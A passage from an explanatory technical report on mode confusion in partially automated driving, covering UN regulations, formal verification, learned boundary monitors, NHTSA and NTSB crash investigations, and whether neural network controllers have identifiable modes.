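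A single threshold also makes the system switch on and off repeatedly when the quality of the markings hovers around it. The regulation requires manufacturers to prevent such rapid switching, and a common solution is to use two thresholds. For example, the system might stop assisting when its lane-tracking score falls below 0.4 and start again only when the score rises above 0.6.

At a score of 0.5, the system could then be active or on stand-by, depending on which threshold the score crossed last. A driver looking at the road could not tell which. This violates Byrnes and Sturton's consistent-behaviour property, because a hidden variable determines the mode. The second threshold prevents rapid switching between modes, but the driver needs a display to know whether the system is active.

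For Level 2, it seems clearest to model the road separately from the car's modes. "Active, adequate" and "active, inadequate" are then different states of the car and road together, and the car's mode changes only when it detects the boundary and responds. The analyst still has to find out where the system is inadequate, which the car's mode diagram does not show.

### Level 3 adds a deadline

At Level 3, the driver's duty changes. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, allows the driver to activate the system only if the weather, the road and several other conditions are suitable. If one of these conditions no longer holds, the system must normally issue a takeover request at once. Leaving the ODD is then an explicit transition, provided the car detects it.

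The transition also has a timetable.

| Time after the takeover request begins | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Give a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, and keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Make the warning stronger and add a vibration unless the car is stationary |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not responded, begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" that brings the car to a stop |
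| After the car has stopped | Switch off, and remain unavailable until the next engine start |

A severe failure is an exception, because the car may then begin to stop immediately.

The regulation distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as missing lane markings or bad weather. Before a planned event, the car has to make its request early enough to stop in time if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the usual limit for the manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. Unless it slows down earlier, the car has to make the request at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

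For an unplanned event, the car has to make the request only when it detects the problem. At 130 km/h, a car that detects the end of the lane markings 100 metres ahead reaches that point in less than three seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car could continue without markings for another seven seconds before it begins to stop. The system therefore has to perform adequately for some distance beyond the conditions in which a driver may activate it. This means $A$ has to extend beyond $D$, whereas at Level 2 the driver is supposed to cover the difference.

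A machine model of this system therefore needs a clock as well as states, as the BMW driver's mistake about the roadworks message suggested.

### How a boundary becomes a state

An analyst can put a boundary into a formal model as a condition on continuous variables, such as speed and distance. *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2008) presents a way to turn such conditions into the kind of finite model that divergence analysis uses. A hybrid system has modes, as an autopilot does, and continuous quantities that change according to equations.

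Their simpler example is a driver who sees a traffic light turn yellow. The light stays yellow for 4 seconds and the intersection is 10 metres long. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then either brakes at 4 m/s² or accelerates at 2 m/s², up to a speed limit of 24 m/s. At speed $v$ and distance $x$ from the intersection, the driver can stop in time if

$$x \ge 1.5v + \frac{v^2}{8}.$$

At 15 m/s, a driver needs at least 51 metres to stop and can clear the intersection before the light turns red from up to 56 metres away. Between 51 and 56 metres, either choice works. At 24 m/s, stopping takes 108 metres, but the driver can clear the intersection only from 86 metres or less. Between 86 and 108 metres, the driver will run the red light whatever they do.

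The two conditions divide the combinations of speed and distance into four regions: the driver can only stop, can only go, can do either or can do neither. Oishi and colleagues make each region a discrete state and add an event for each movement between regions. An existing program for finite models can then check whether a display gives the driver enough information. Their proposed dashboard device has five messages, including "Accelerate or Brake" and "Unsafe".

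The same method applies to an aircraft landing automatically. If the runway is blocked, the pilot has to abort the landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing*, an earlier version of the study by Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, sets speed limits of 55.6 to 87.5 m/s for the final part of the landing and 63.8 to 97.7 m/s for the go-around. The limits differ because the pilot changes the flap setting, which changes the speed at which the aircraft stalls.

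An aircraft landing at 60 m/s is within its limits, but it becomes too slow if the pilot starts a go-around and immediately changes the flaps. The autopilot is in the same mode at 65 m/s as at 60 m/s, but the same pilot action has a different result at each speed.

Comparing speed limits is not enough, because an aircraft can be within its limits and still be certain to leave them a moment later. The researchers therefore calculated, for each mode, the region of speeds, flight angles and altitudes from which the autopilot can keep the aircraft within its limits, and then looked at where these regions overlap. In the earlier study, a safe go-around was possible only from a fairly small region. The 2008 model also let the pilot gain speed before changing the flaps, and the region became considerably larger.

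The researchers reduced the 111-state finite model of the landing to a smaller model for the pilot's display. They report that the method correctly predicted problems between pilots and automation in flight simulator tests. However, the finer calculations took up to a day with only three continuous variables.

This suggests that crossing a boundary can call for a separate state, and even a message on the display, without changing the machine's mode. The pilot needs to know that a go-around is no longer safe, even though the autopilot has not changed what it is doing.

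Some boundaries of driver assistance fit this method well. To follow a bend of radius $r$ at speed $v$, a car needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$. If its lane centring can provide at most 3 m/s², the boundary on a bend of radius 300 metres is 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. An analyst can calculate when a car will cross that boundary and how early it should slow down or warn the driver.

Faded markings are harder because no equation describes how well a camera will recognise worn paint through a wet windscreen. Researchers have to estimate the boundary for a learned vision system from examples.

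### Learning the boundary from examples

Torfah and Seshia propose learning a runtime monitor, a program that runs alongside the system and predicts whether the system is about to leave the conditions in which it is safe. The method treats the learned components as a black box, so it doesn't depend on understanding how they work. The monitor bases its predictions on a sequence of observations the car can make while driving. For lane centring, these might include speed, the rain sensor's readings and how steadily the software has tracked the lane over the last few seconds.

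The method relies on counterexample-guided refinement. In general, such an algorithm proposes a monitor that fits the examples so far, then searches for a case that the monitor gets wrong. It adds this case to the examples and repeats the process until the search finds no more mistakes. Conformance testing then checks whether the monitor's predictions match the system's behavior. Torfah and Seshia evaluated their approach on a case study of autonomous driving.

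*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) points out that reacting only after a violation has occurred is often too late. If the monitor predicts the crossing early enough, the car can switch to stand-by or issue a takeover request. This brings $E$ closer to $A$ and gives the analyst an event to put in the machine model.

The quality of the observations limits the quality of the result. Two stretches of road may produce the same rain-sensor readings and the same output from the tracking software, although the car can handle only one of them. A monitor that cannot distinguish the two has to allow both or reject both.

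Testing has a similar limit. If a monitor misses none of 300 randomly chosen crossings in a simulator, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of crossings drawn in the same way. The test gives little evidence of how the monitor would perform on a kind of road the simulator does not include.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a car is about to leave the conditions in which its system is adequate in 1% of the minutes it drives. Suppose also that a monitor catches 90% of these cases but raises an alarm in 5% of the other minutes. Only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. Drivers would probably learn to ignore such a monitor, and if it switched the system off at every alarm, they would face many more mode changes than without it.

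There is also no standard way to build these monitors. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found that existing work had neither a direct quantitative expression of the ODD nor a general monitoring strategy for learning-based systems.

### What the rules require

The UN rules require much less detection at Level 2 than at Level 3. The table compares the original text of Regulation 171 with the 2023 text of Regulation 157.

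| Question | Level 2 (Regulation 171) | Level 3 (Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the car have to detect the boundary? | It "shall aim to" | It has to recognise every situation that requires a takeover |
| When does it warn of an approaching boundary? | With "appropriate lead time", if it identifies one | Early enough to stop before a planned event; on detection for an unplanned one |
| What happens at a detected boundary? | It notifies the driver immediately and ends its assistance in a controllable way | It issues a takeover request and keeps driving |

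In Regulation 171, "shall aim to" means that the approval authority generally expects the system to meet the requirement but accepts that this may not always be possible. A manufacturer may even declare a boundary that its car cannot detect, but it must document this and convince the authority that the car is still safe. It must also describe what the car does if the system stays active beyond its boundaries, so the regulation openly allows for $E$ being larger than $D$.

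Rain is one such case. The manufacturer specifies how much sideways acceleration the lane centring can handle, up to 3 m/s² for ordinary cars, with a higher value allowed in some circumstances. Under the regulation, the system must not deactivate just because bad weather prevents it from reaching the specified value. This is sensible, since weak steering assistance in a wet bend is probably safer than a sudden loss of assistance. But a car can therefore comply with the regulation while its lane centring is active and performing worse than specified.

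In the approval documents, the manufacturer declares whether road events such as toll stations, lane endings and long-term construction zones are system boundaries, and whether the car can respond to them or warn the driver early. An early warning is an observation in the formal model. Where the car can neither respond nor warn, the analyst can learn of a possible silent failure from the documents instead of discovering it on the road.

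In the original Regulation 171, the sections on hands-off driving and on manoeuvres initiated by the car were empty. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a new version that allows cars to overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers can have their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by ETSC, a European road safety group that considers the technology risky.

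The contracting countries adopted this version, the 02 series of amendments, in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Such amendments take effect unless enough countries object within six months of notification (European Commission, 2025), so this one was not yet in force in early October 2026. A separate proposal from April, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would clarify the previous version's requirements for detecting boundaries.

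The June session also adopted a UN Regulation for automated driving systems at Level 3 and above, and a matching global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The United States and China do not apply UN Regulations. They belong to the separate agreement behind the global technical regulation, but that regulation takes effect in a country only through national law, and it does not cover Level 2.

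At the January meeting, Norway's representative welcomed the improved driver monitoring in the new Regulation 171 but had reservations about the rest. According to GlobalAutoRegs, he warned that hands-off driving and manoeuvres initiated by the car might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. If a car overtakes by itself while the driver's hands are off the wheel, the driver may trust it in more conditions, even if it can't handle any more of them than before.

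## Which kinds of divergence appear in crash investigations?

After a serious crash, investigators can often determine which assistance function was on and whether anyone braked, and sometimes where the driver was looking. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can seek recalls, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes and can only make recommendations. Their reports and one court case give enough detail to ask what kind of mistake each driver made. The driver may have been wrong about which function was engaged, what conditions it was made for, or how well it performs, or may not have been paying attention. All the cars discussed below had partial automation.

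### 956 Autopilot crashes

NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot after a fatal crash in May 2016 and closed that case without identifying a defect trend. It opened a new investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes at scenes marked by emergency lights, flares or cones, and closed it in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. The closing report, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), excludes 489 of these because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was unrelated. It sorts the other 467 into three groups.

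In 111 crashes, the driver inadvertently switched off Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, and the car left the road. This group comes closest to mode confusion in its first sense. Most Tesla owners in the IIHS survey wrongly believed that lane centring stays on while they steer, which could explain some of these crashes. But the report classifies the crashes by what drivers did, not by what they believed, so some drivers may have noticed the change and lost control anyway.

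In another 145 crashes, the car left a road with poor grip, such as a wet one. NHTSA notes that the car let drivers use Autopilot in these conditions, although Tesla recommended against it. The drivers may not have known the recommendation, or they may have known it but not realised how slippery the road was.

The largest group consists of 211 frontal collisions in which an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. According to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*, drivers in 78 crashes had at least five seconds to react. They may not have been looking, or they may have looked straight at the obstacle and waited for the car to act, as some of the Volvo test drivers did. A driver's failure to react is therefore weak evidence of which mistake the driver made.

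NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. Tesla had already recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 for a software update meant partly "to reduce mode confusion". According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. The update made alerts more prominent and made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. These changes address the 111 crashes more directly than the 211. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a review of whether the remedy worked, citing its own tests and crashes in updated cars.

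### A foot on the accelerator

The clearest individual case of a driver misjudging what was engaged comes from a court. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe (Electrek, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

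McGee had expected the system to brake for obstacles, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict*. But Insurance Journal (2025) reported from the trial that data from the car showed he was pressing the accelerator, which had taken the car 17 mph over the speed limit. Pressing the pedal overrides the automatic speed control, including its braking, but leaves the steering assistance on.

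In terms of the cruise control models, the speed control was in Override and the driver believed it was in Speed Control or Following. The mistake is easy to make because the working half of the system still kept the car in its lane. In the Delft survey, roughly a quarter of respondents expected a car to keep its distance after the driver pressed the accelerator. McGee may also not have realised that his foot was on the pedal while he was reaching for the phone. In that case, a better user model would not have helped, but a loud warning that the car would not brake might have.

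The other kinds of mistake were probably present too. The crash happened at a T-junction on a two-lane county road, and the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot only for controlled-access highways but chose not to restrict it to them. It is also uncertain whether the car would have stopped for the Tahoe if McGee's foot had been off the pedal. If it would not have stopped, he was wrong about what the car could do as well as which mode it was in.

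In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Tesla's share was about 243 million dollars, most of it punitive damages, and a federal judge upheld the award in February 2026. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal, arguing that the driver was solely at fault because he was speeding and his foot had overridden Autopilot. McGee's account suggests that he had missed this mode change, which is central to Tesla's defence. The jury was apportioning responsibility, so the 33% doesn't measure how much of the crash was due to confusion.

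### Cameras in glare and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), concerns a boundary that the car may not detect. FSD is still partial automation and relies only on cameras to see the road. Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions have degraded the cameras' view, and to warn the driver.

NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 with four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records revealed further crashes of this type, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

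As with the undetected motorcycle, the driver can see the glare but can't tell whether it is impairing the cameras. However, NHTSA's documents describe only how the car behaved, not whether the drivers trusted FSD in glare, had never thought about it or were looking elsewhere.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the problem with glare. NHTSA nevertheless moved the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, the stage that can lead to a recall. According to NHTSA's opening document, the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, six more possibly related incidents, and doubts about the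 updated software.

### Ford's 65 mph threshold

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. Both Fords were in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, and neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes both crashes in unusual detail.

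The San Antonio driver seems to have known which mode he was in. In a ten-minute recording that ended about five and a half minutes before the crash, the car twice switched from BlueCruise's hands-free mode to its hands-on mode, displaying an alert. Each time, it detected his hands on the wheel within two seconds. He correctly told police at the scene that BlueCruise had been engaged. He was also using it in clear weather on a road Ford had approved for hands-free driving.

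The driver was less likely to know how the car treated stationary vehicles. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and needless sudden braking is dangerous at high speed. The car was travelling at 74.7 mph. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system but does not mention the 65 mph threshold.

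A driver might count on the automatic emergency braking, which according to the manual can detect stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such a system to react to a stationary car when traveling at high speed at night.

The threshold works like a mode change that the display doesn't show. At 64 mph the cruise control may brake for a stopped car, and at 66 mph it will not. If an analyst had Ford's specification and labeled the two speed ranges as separate modes, the program would find the divergence, but an analyst with only the manual would miss it. FSD's trouble with glare and the trouble with faded lane markings have no such written threshold.

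The NTSB thought the driver understood BlueCruise's limitations, based partly on his 11,000 miles in the car and his conversation with Ford afterwards, but he probably could not have understood the threshold. Knowing about it might not have saved the Honda's driver, because the Ford's driver was mostly looking at the navigation screen during the roughly 12 seconds when the Honda was in clear view. The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation, and named the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor.

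In the Philadelphia crash, the driver's beliefs are largely unknown because the NTSB could not interview her. It estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. She was driving at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone and was probably using a phone. The car's sensors detected the stopped vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, shortly after another car swerved out of the way.

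Ford pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk and that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported. Ford also promised to consider the recommendations seriously. The lack of defects is consistent with the NTSB's criticism, because the cruise control was working as Ford had designed it when it ignored a stationary car in San Antonio.

### How the cars classified their drivers

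Whatever the drivers got wrong about their cars, in both Ford crashes the car was also wrong about its driver.

BlueCruise monitors the driver with a camera and alerts them after five seconds of continuous looking away. A glance at the road lasting 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver could therefore keep alternating 4.8 seconds of looking away with 0.2-second glances and never get an alert, while watching the road only 4% of the time. At the San Antonio driver's speed, the car covers 160 metres during each look away.

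The driver had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked ahead for a total of either 0.4 seconds or about 1 second (the NTSB report gives both figures). The monitoring system still classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. In Philadelphia, the monitoring system recorded five seconds of gaze towards the windscreen, but its camera image shows the driver holding what looks like a phone in front of her.

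When driver monitoring misses distraction, the car could treat the driver as attentive, and the driver could be misled too. Someone who gets an alert whenever they look away for too long may reasonably take silence to mean they are paying enough attention. An analyst could extend the formal method to cover this by adding a third description, of the assumptions about the user built into the machine, and searching for states where those assumptions are wrong. The NTSB recommended that Ford detect short glances that add up over time and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone.

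### Sorting the cases

The table gives the most likely reading of each case. "Unclear" means that the published evidence supports more than one answer.

| Case | Wrong about what was engaged | Wrong about suitable conditions | Wrong about competence | Not attending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot: Autosteer switched off (111) | Likely | Unclear | Unclear | In some |
| Autopilot: poor grip (145) | No sign | Likely | Likely | In some |
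| Autopilot: frontal collisions (211) | No sign | Unclear | Likely in many | Likely in many |
| FSD: reduced visibility (9) | No sign | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ford, San Antonio | No | No sign | Likely | Yes |
| Ford, Philadelphia | No sign | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, and drunk |
| Tesla, Key Largo | Yes, about braking | Unclear | Likely | Yes |

In under a quarter of the 467 Autopilot crashes, and in one of the three individual cases, the driver was likely confused about what was engaged. The formal method handles this kind of divergence best. More often, drivers misjudged the system's competence or were inattentive, and these two problems tend to occur together.

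The NTSB attributes the inattention to the misjudgement, because a driver who trusts the car has less reason to watch the road. This is plausible, but much of the NTSB's evidence for that trust is the inattention itself. Drivers also look at phones and navigation screens in cars without automation. If the San Antonio driver would have looked at the screen just as much while steering by hand, his beliefs about BlueCruise explain little of his inattention.

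### Which crashes reach the files

These proportions do not show how common each mistake is on the road, because the files contain only serious crashes. US manufacturers must report a crash if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash involved a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.

Suppose drivers wrongly believe the automated steering is on 1,000 times, and only one of these episodes ends in a reportable crash because drivers notice the mistake in time in the rest. Suppose they also wrongly expect the car to stop for a stationary vehicle 100 times, and five of these episodes end in a reportable crash. The second mistake would appear in the crash files five times as often as the first, although it happened a tenth as often.

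Even serious crashes can go unreported. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. It filed 35 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, and in 16 of them its source was the driver or the driver's representative. Manufacturers find out about crashes in different ways, so their totals are a poor basis for comparing their cars. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data had prevented a uniform search for FSD crashes. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

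Published crash records can omit even which mode the car was in. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a fatal crash in which Tesla had reported its driver assistance as engaged, but the details were redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same problem a month later. Also that October, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, and its driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends noted that investigators had not confirmed this, so the main evidence for the car's mode was what the driver believed it to be.

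The reports also don't give the distance people drove with each function on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the 467 Autopilot crashes or compare it with the rate for manual driving on the same roads.

The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require that cars with partial automation record when the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults occurred. These records would usually show which mode the car was in but not what the driver believed, and drivers' accounts can change. The San Antonio driver told police at the scene that he had not seen the Honda clearly. Two weeks later, according to Ford's notes, he said he had "definitely" been paying attention to the road. Police could easily improve the evidence by asking every driver at the scene which functions they thought were on and what they expected the car to do.

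## Do learned controllers have modes?

In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2002) reviewed the research on mode confusion and found it "surprisingly unclear" what a mode is. Some papers gave no definition, and others gave only an implicit or informal one. This mattered little while designers wrote down a system's modes, but an analyst studying a neural network trained to drive has to decide what its modes are.

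Bredereke and Lankenau's own definition of a mode uses only the machine's observable behavior. A mode is everything the machine might do from now on, leaving out differences that don't matter for safety. Their example is Rolland, a robotic wheelchair that its user and its software steer together. Suppose the wheels are about to turn to 30 degrees in one state and 35 degrees in another. If the difference has no effect on avoiding obstacles, the two states belong to the same mode.

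The formal version uses pairs $(s, X)$, where $s$ is a sequence of events and $X$ is a set of events that the machine may refuse to perform after $s$. A mode is a set of such pairs. The user is safe from confusion if the user model allows for every sequence the machine can produce and every refusal it can make. This condition is stricter than full control, which can hold even if an expected event never happens. For example, Bredereke and Lankenau count it as mode confusion if a driver's model requires the car to brake after the vehicle ahead brakes, but the car might not.

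Nothing in this definition requires written logic, so a learned controller has modes too, but perhaps millions of them. Divergence analysis needs more than that:

- The classes must be few enough for a program to search and a person to remember.
- Behaviour within each class must be consistent enough for the user to know whether to act.
- The user must be able to learn the boundaries, perceive them or see them on a display.

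The gearbox with audible shifts meets all three conditions. With a silent shift, it fails the last.

### Written logic around a network

A learned controller's most obvious modes are in the ordinary code around its neural network. In "end-to-end" driving, a single network turns camera images into driving commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla scrapped its older, modular code for such a design. But someone still has to switch the system on, and the pedals and steering wheel must override it. UN Regulation 171 distinguishes active from inactive systems, however the car computes its steering. An analyst can model these states the same way as those of cruise control.

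Some cars have more written logic than this. NVIDIA describes the Mercedes-Benz CLA as pairing an end-to-end system with a parallel "classical safety stack". According to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), the second system is rules-based, and a "policy and safety evaluator" falls back on it when confidence is low. NVIDIA offers the software for cars from "Level 2++", an industry label for advanced partial automation, to Level 4, where the car needs no driver under set conditions.

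A simple machine model of such a car has four states: off, learned driving, fallback driving and override. The switch from learned to fallback driving is an internal event unless the car signals it. Suppose the learned system overtakes slow lorries and the fallback does not. A driver who misses the switch will wait behind a slow lorry, expecting the car to overtake. As with lane centring, the program finds the problem only if the analyst has labelled the states.

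Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also checks its network's output. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies each path the learned driver proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer enforces physical limits and traffic laws, but also calls it "AI-based". An analyst hoping to read the layer's rules might therefore find another learned system instead.

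In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns against relying on a single end-to-end system because even the best models "still hallucinate". Waymo competes with companies that use such systems, so it has an interest in this argument. Its passengers also don't have to supervise the car, so which layer is in control matters less to them than to a Level 2 driver.

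The written states are few, and the driver controls many of the changes between them. But "learned driving" covers too much. A driver can expect a car in Following to keep its distance, but knowing only that the network is driving isn't enough to predict whether the car will yield at the next junction. More useful modes would have to divide up the network's own behaviour.

### Three pieces a driver could name

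In many networks, each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\text{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which outputs $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) describes each unit as having "two operational modes", zero and non-zero. As long as no unit switches modes, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. The network therefore divides all possible inputs into regions, each with its own linear formula.

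Here is an invented controller with two units that follows the car ahead:

$$u = \text{relu}(g) - 2\,\text{relu}(-g-1).$$

The output $u$ is the acceleration in m/s². The input $g$ is the gap to the car ahead minus a target of 50 metres, in units of 10 metres, so a gap of 60 metres gives $g = 1$.

| Gap | Units switched on | Acceleration | What a driver would call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50 m | First | $g$ | Speeding up |
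| 40 to 50 m | Neither | 0 | Coasting |
| Below 40 m | Second | $2g + 2$ | Braking |

This looks promising because there are only three pieces and each has an everyday name, but even pieces that a driver could name may be finer than the modes a driver needs. Adaptive cruise control also speeds up, coasts and brakes, and its designers treat all three as part of Following. The driver can feel the car change speed and does not have to use the buttons or pedals differently.

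### How many pieces?

In a network with one layer of units, each unit switches along a flat boundary. With two inputs the boundary is a line, and with three it is a plane. The pieces are the regions into which these boundaries cut the space of inputs. For $n_1$ units and $n_0$ inputs, the greatest possible number of pieces is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n_0} \binom{n_1}{i}.$$

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) traces this formula to the 2013 paper and a 1975 theorem in geometry. With two units and one input, it gives $1 + 2 = 3$ pieces, as in the example. With 64 units and 10 inputs, it gives 184,144,458,889. An analyst inspecting one piece a second would need more than 5,800 years. *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network* (2020) shows that limiting the inputs to a realistic range doesn't lower the maximum, because the weights can place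 all the boundaries inside that range.

A controller in use may visit far fewer pieces. A straight line through the inputs of this 64-unit network crosses each boundary at most once, so it passes through at most 65 pieces. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues trained networks of 32 to 192 units to move simulated robots and counted the boundaries each robot crossed during a run. The density of boundaries along the run was roughly proportional to the number of units. Robots with a repeating gait also returned to the same pieces.

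That makes it easier to describe an ordinary run. It is less useful for finding surprises, because a car may enter the relevant pieces only in rare situations.

Cohan and colleagues compare the pieces to gain scheduling, in which engineers use different control rules for different operating conditions. An aircraft might have one linear rule for low speeds and another for high speeds. These rules could serve as modes, because an engineer chooses a few of them and records the boundaries between them. A trained network may have far more pieces and no record of why the boundaries are where they are.

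Counting the pieces is also hard for a computer. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so probably no efficient method works for every network. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one distinct piece can be hard.

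They also found six definitions of a linear piece in the literature, and these can give different counts. One of their example networks, with six hidden units, has seven pieces if we count the combinations of units that can be on, but three if we count the different formulas it computes.

Some networks have no linear pieces. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, generally include smooth functions that curve everywhere. Wayve, a British company, uses a single transformer for the whole driving task, according to Understanding AI. An analyst would have to look for modes in such a network's behavior, because its structure isn't already divided into pieces.

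### Which pieces can share a name?

An analyst could try to reduce the number of pieces by merging those that look alike to the driver. The safest way is to merge pieces with the same formula, which reduces the six-unit network from seven pieces to three without changing its output.

Small differences between pieces often don't matter either. Suppose we add a third unit, $0.1\,\text{relu}(g-2)$, to the invented controller. It creates a new piece at gaps above 70 metres. At a gap of 80 metres, the car now accelerates at 3.1 m/s² instead of 3.0. The driver won't notice, so "speeding up" can cover both pieces.

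Small differences can add up, though. Imagine a row of 21 pieces, each braking 0.3 m/s² harder than the one before. The driver can't tell neighbours apart, but the first piece coasts and the last brakes at 6 m/s². An analyst who merges neighbours that feel alike will put coasting and emergency braking in the same mode. To avoid this, the analyst has to draw a boundary between two pieces that feel the same to the driver.

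A merger can also fail when two situations look identical now but lead to different behaviour later, as with the low gears. Suppose training has made the controller sensitive to the quality of the camera image:

$$u = \text{relu}(g) - 2\,\text{relu}(-g-1-3s).$$

Here $s$ is 0 for a clear image and 1 for a washed-out one. The table shows the acceleration as the gap closes.

| Gap | Clear image ($s=0$) | Washed-out image ($s=1$) |
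|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 0 | 0 |
| 30 m | −2 m/s² | 0 |
| 20 m | −4 m/s² | 0 |
| 10 m | −6 m/s² | 0 |

At 45 metres, the car coasts whether or not the image is clear. Both units are off in each case, so the two cases belong to the same linear piece. But when the gap closes to 30 metres, the car brakes only if the image is clear. By Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, the two cases are different modes, because the car may fail to brake in one but not in the other.

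So a linear piece can be too coarse as well as too fine to match a mode. The first example had three pieces within one mode, while this one has two modes within one piece, separated by a quantity the driver cannot see. As with the silent gear shift, the designer has to change the controller or find a way to show the driver that the image is poor.

### Memory and competence

A controller with memory can respond differently to the same view of the road, depending on earlier input. If its memory settles into a few recurring patterns, each pattern could serve as a mode. Researchers have extracted small state machines from recurrent networks by treating such patterns as states. The driver can't see these internal patterns, so would still need some sign of which one applies.

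Another option is to divide situations by how well the controller handles them, as with "active, adequate" and "active, inadequate" lane centring. This gives only two classes, and the driver most needs to know which one applies. But "inadequate" may mean drifting, braking for no reason or ignoring an obstacle, and each calls for a different response. The boundary between the classes is also hard to find.

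### Modes built in by design

Designers can avoid some of these problems by choosing the modes before they train the controller. In *Program Machine Policy*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023) do this for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid, picking up and putting down markers. Each mode is a short program in a readable language, with commands such as "move" and "turnLeft" and conditions such as "frontIsClear".

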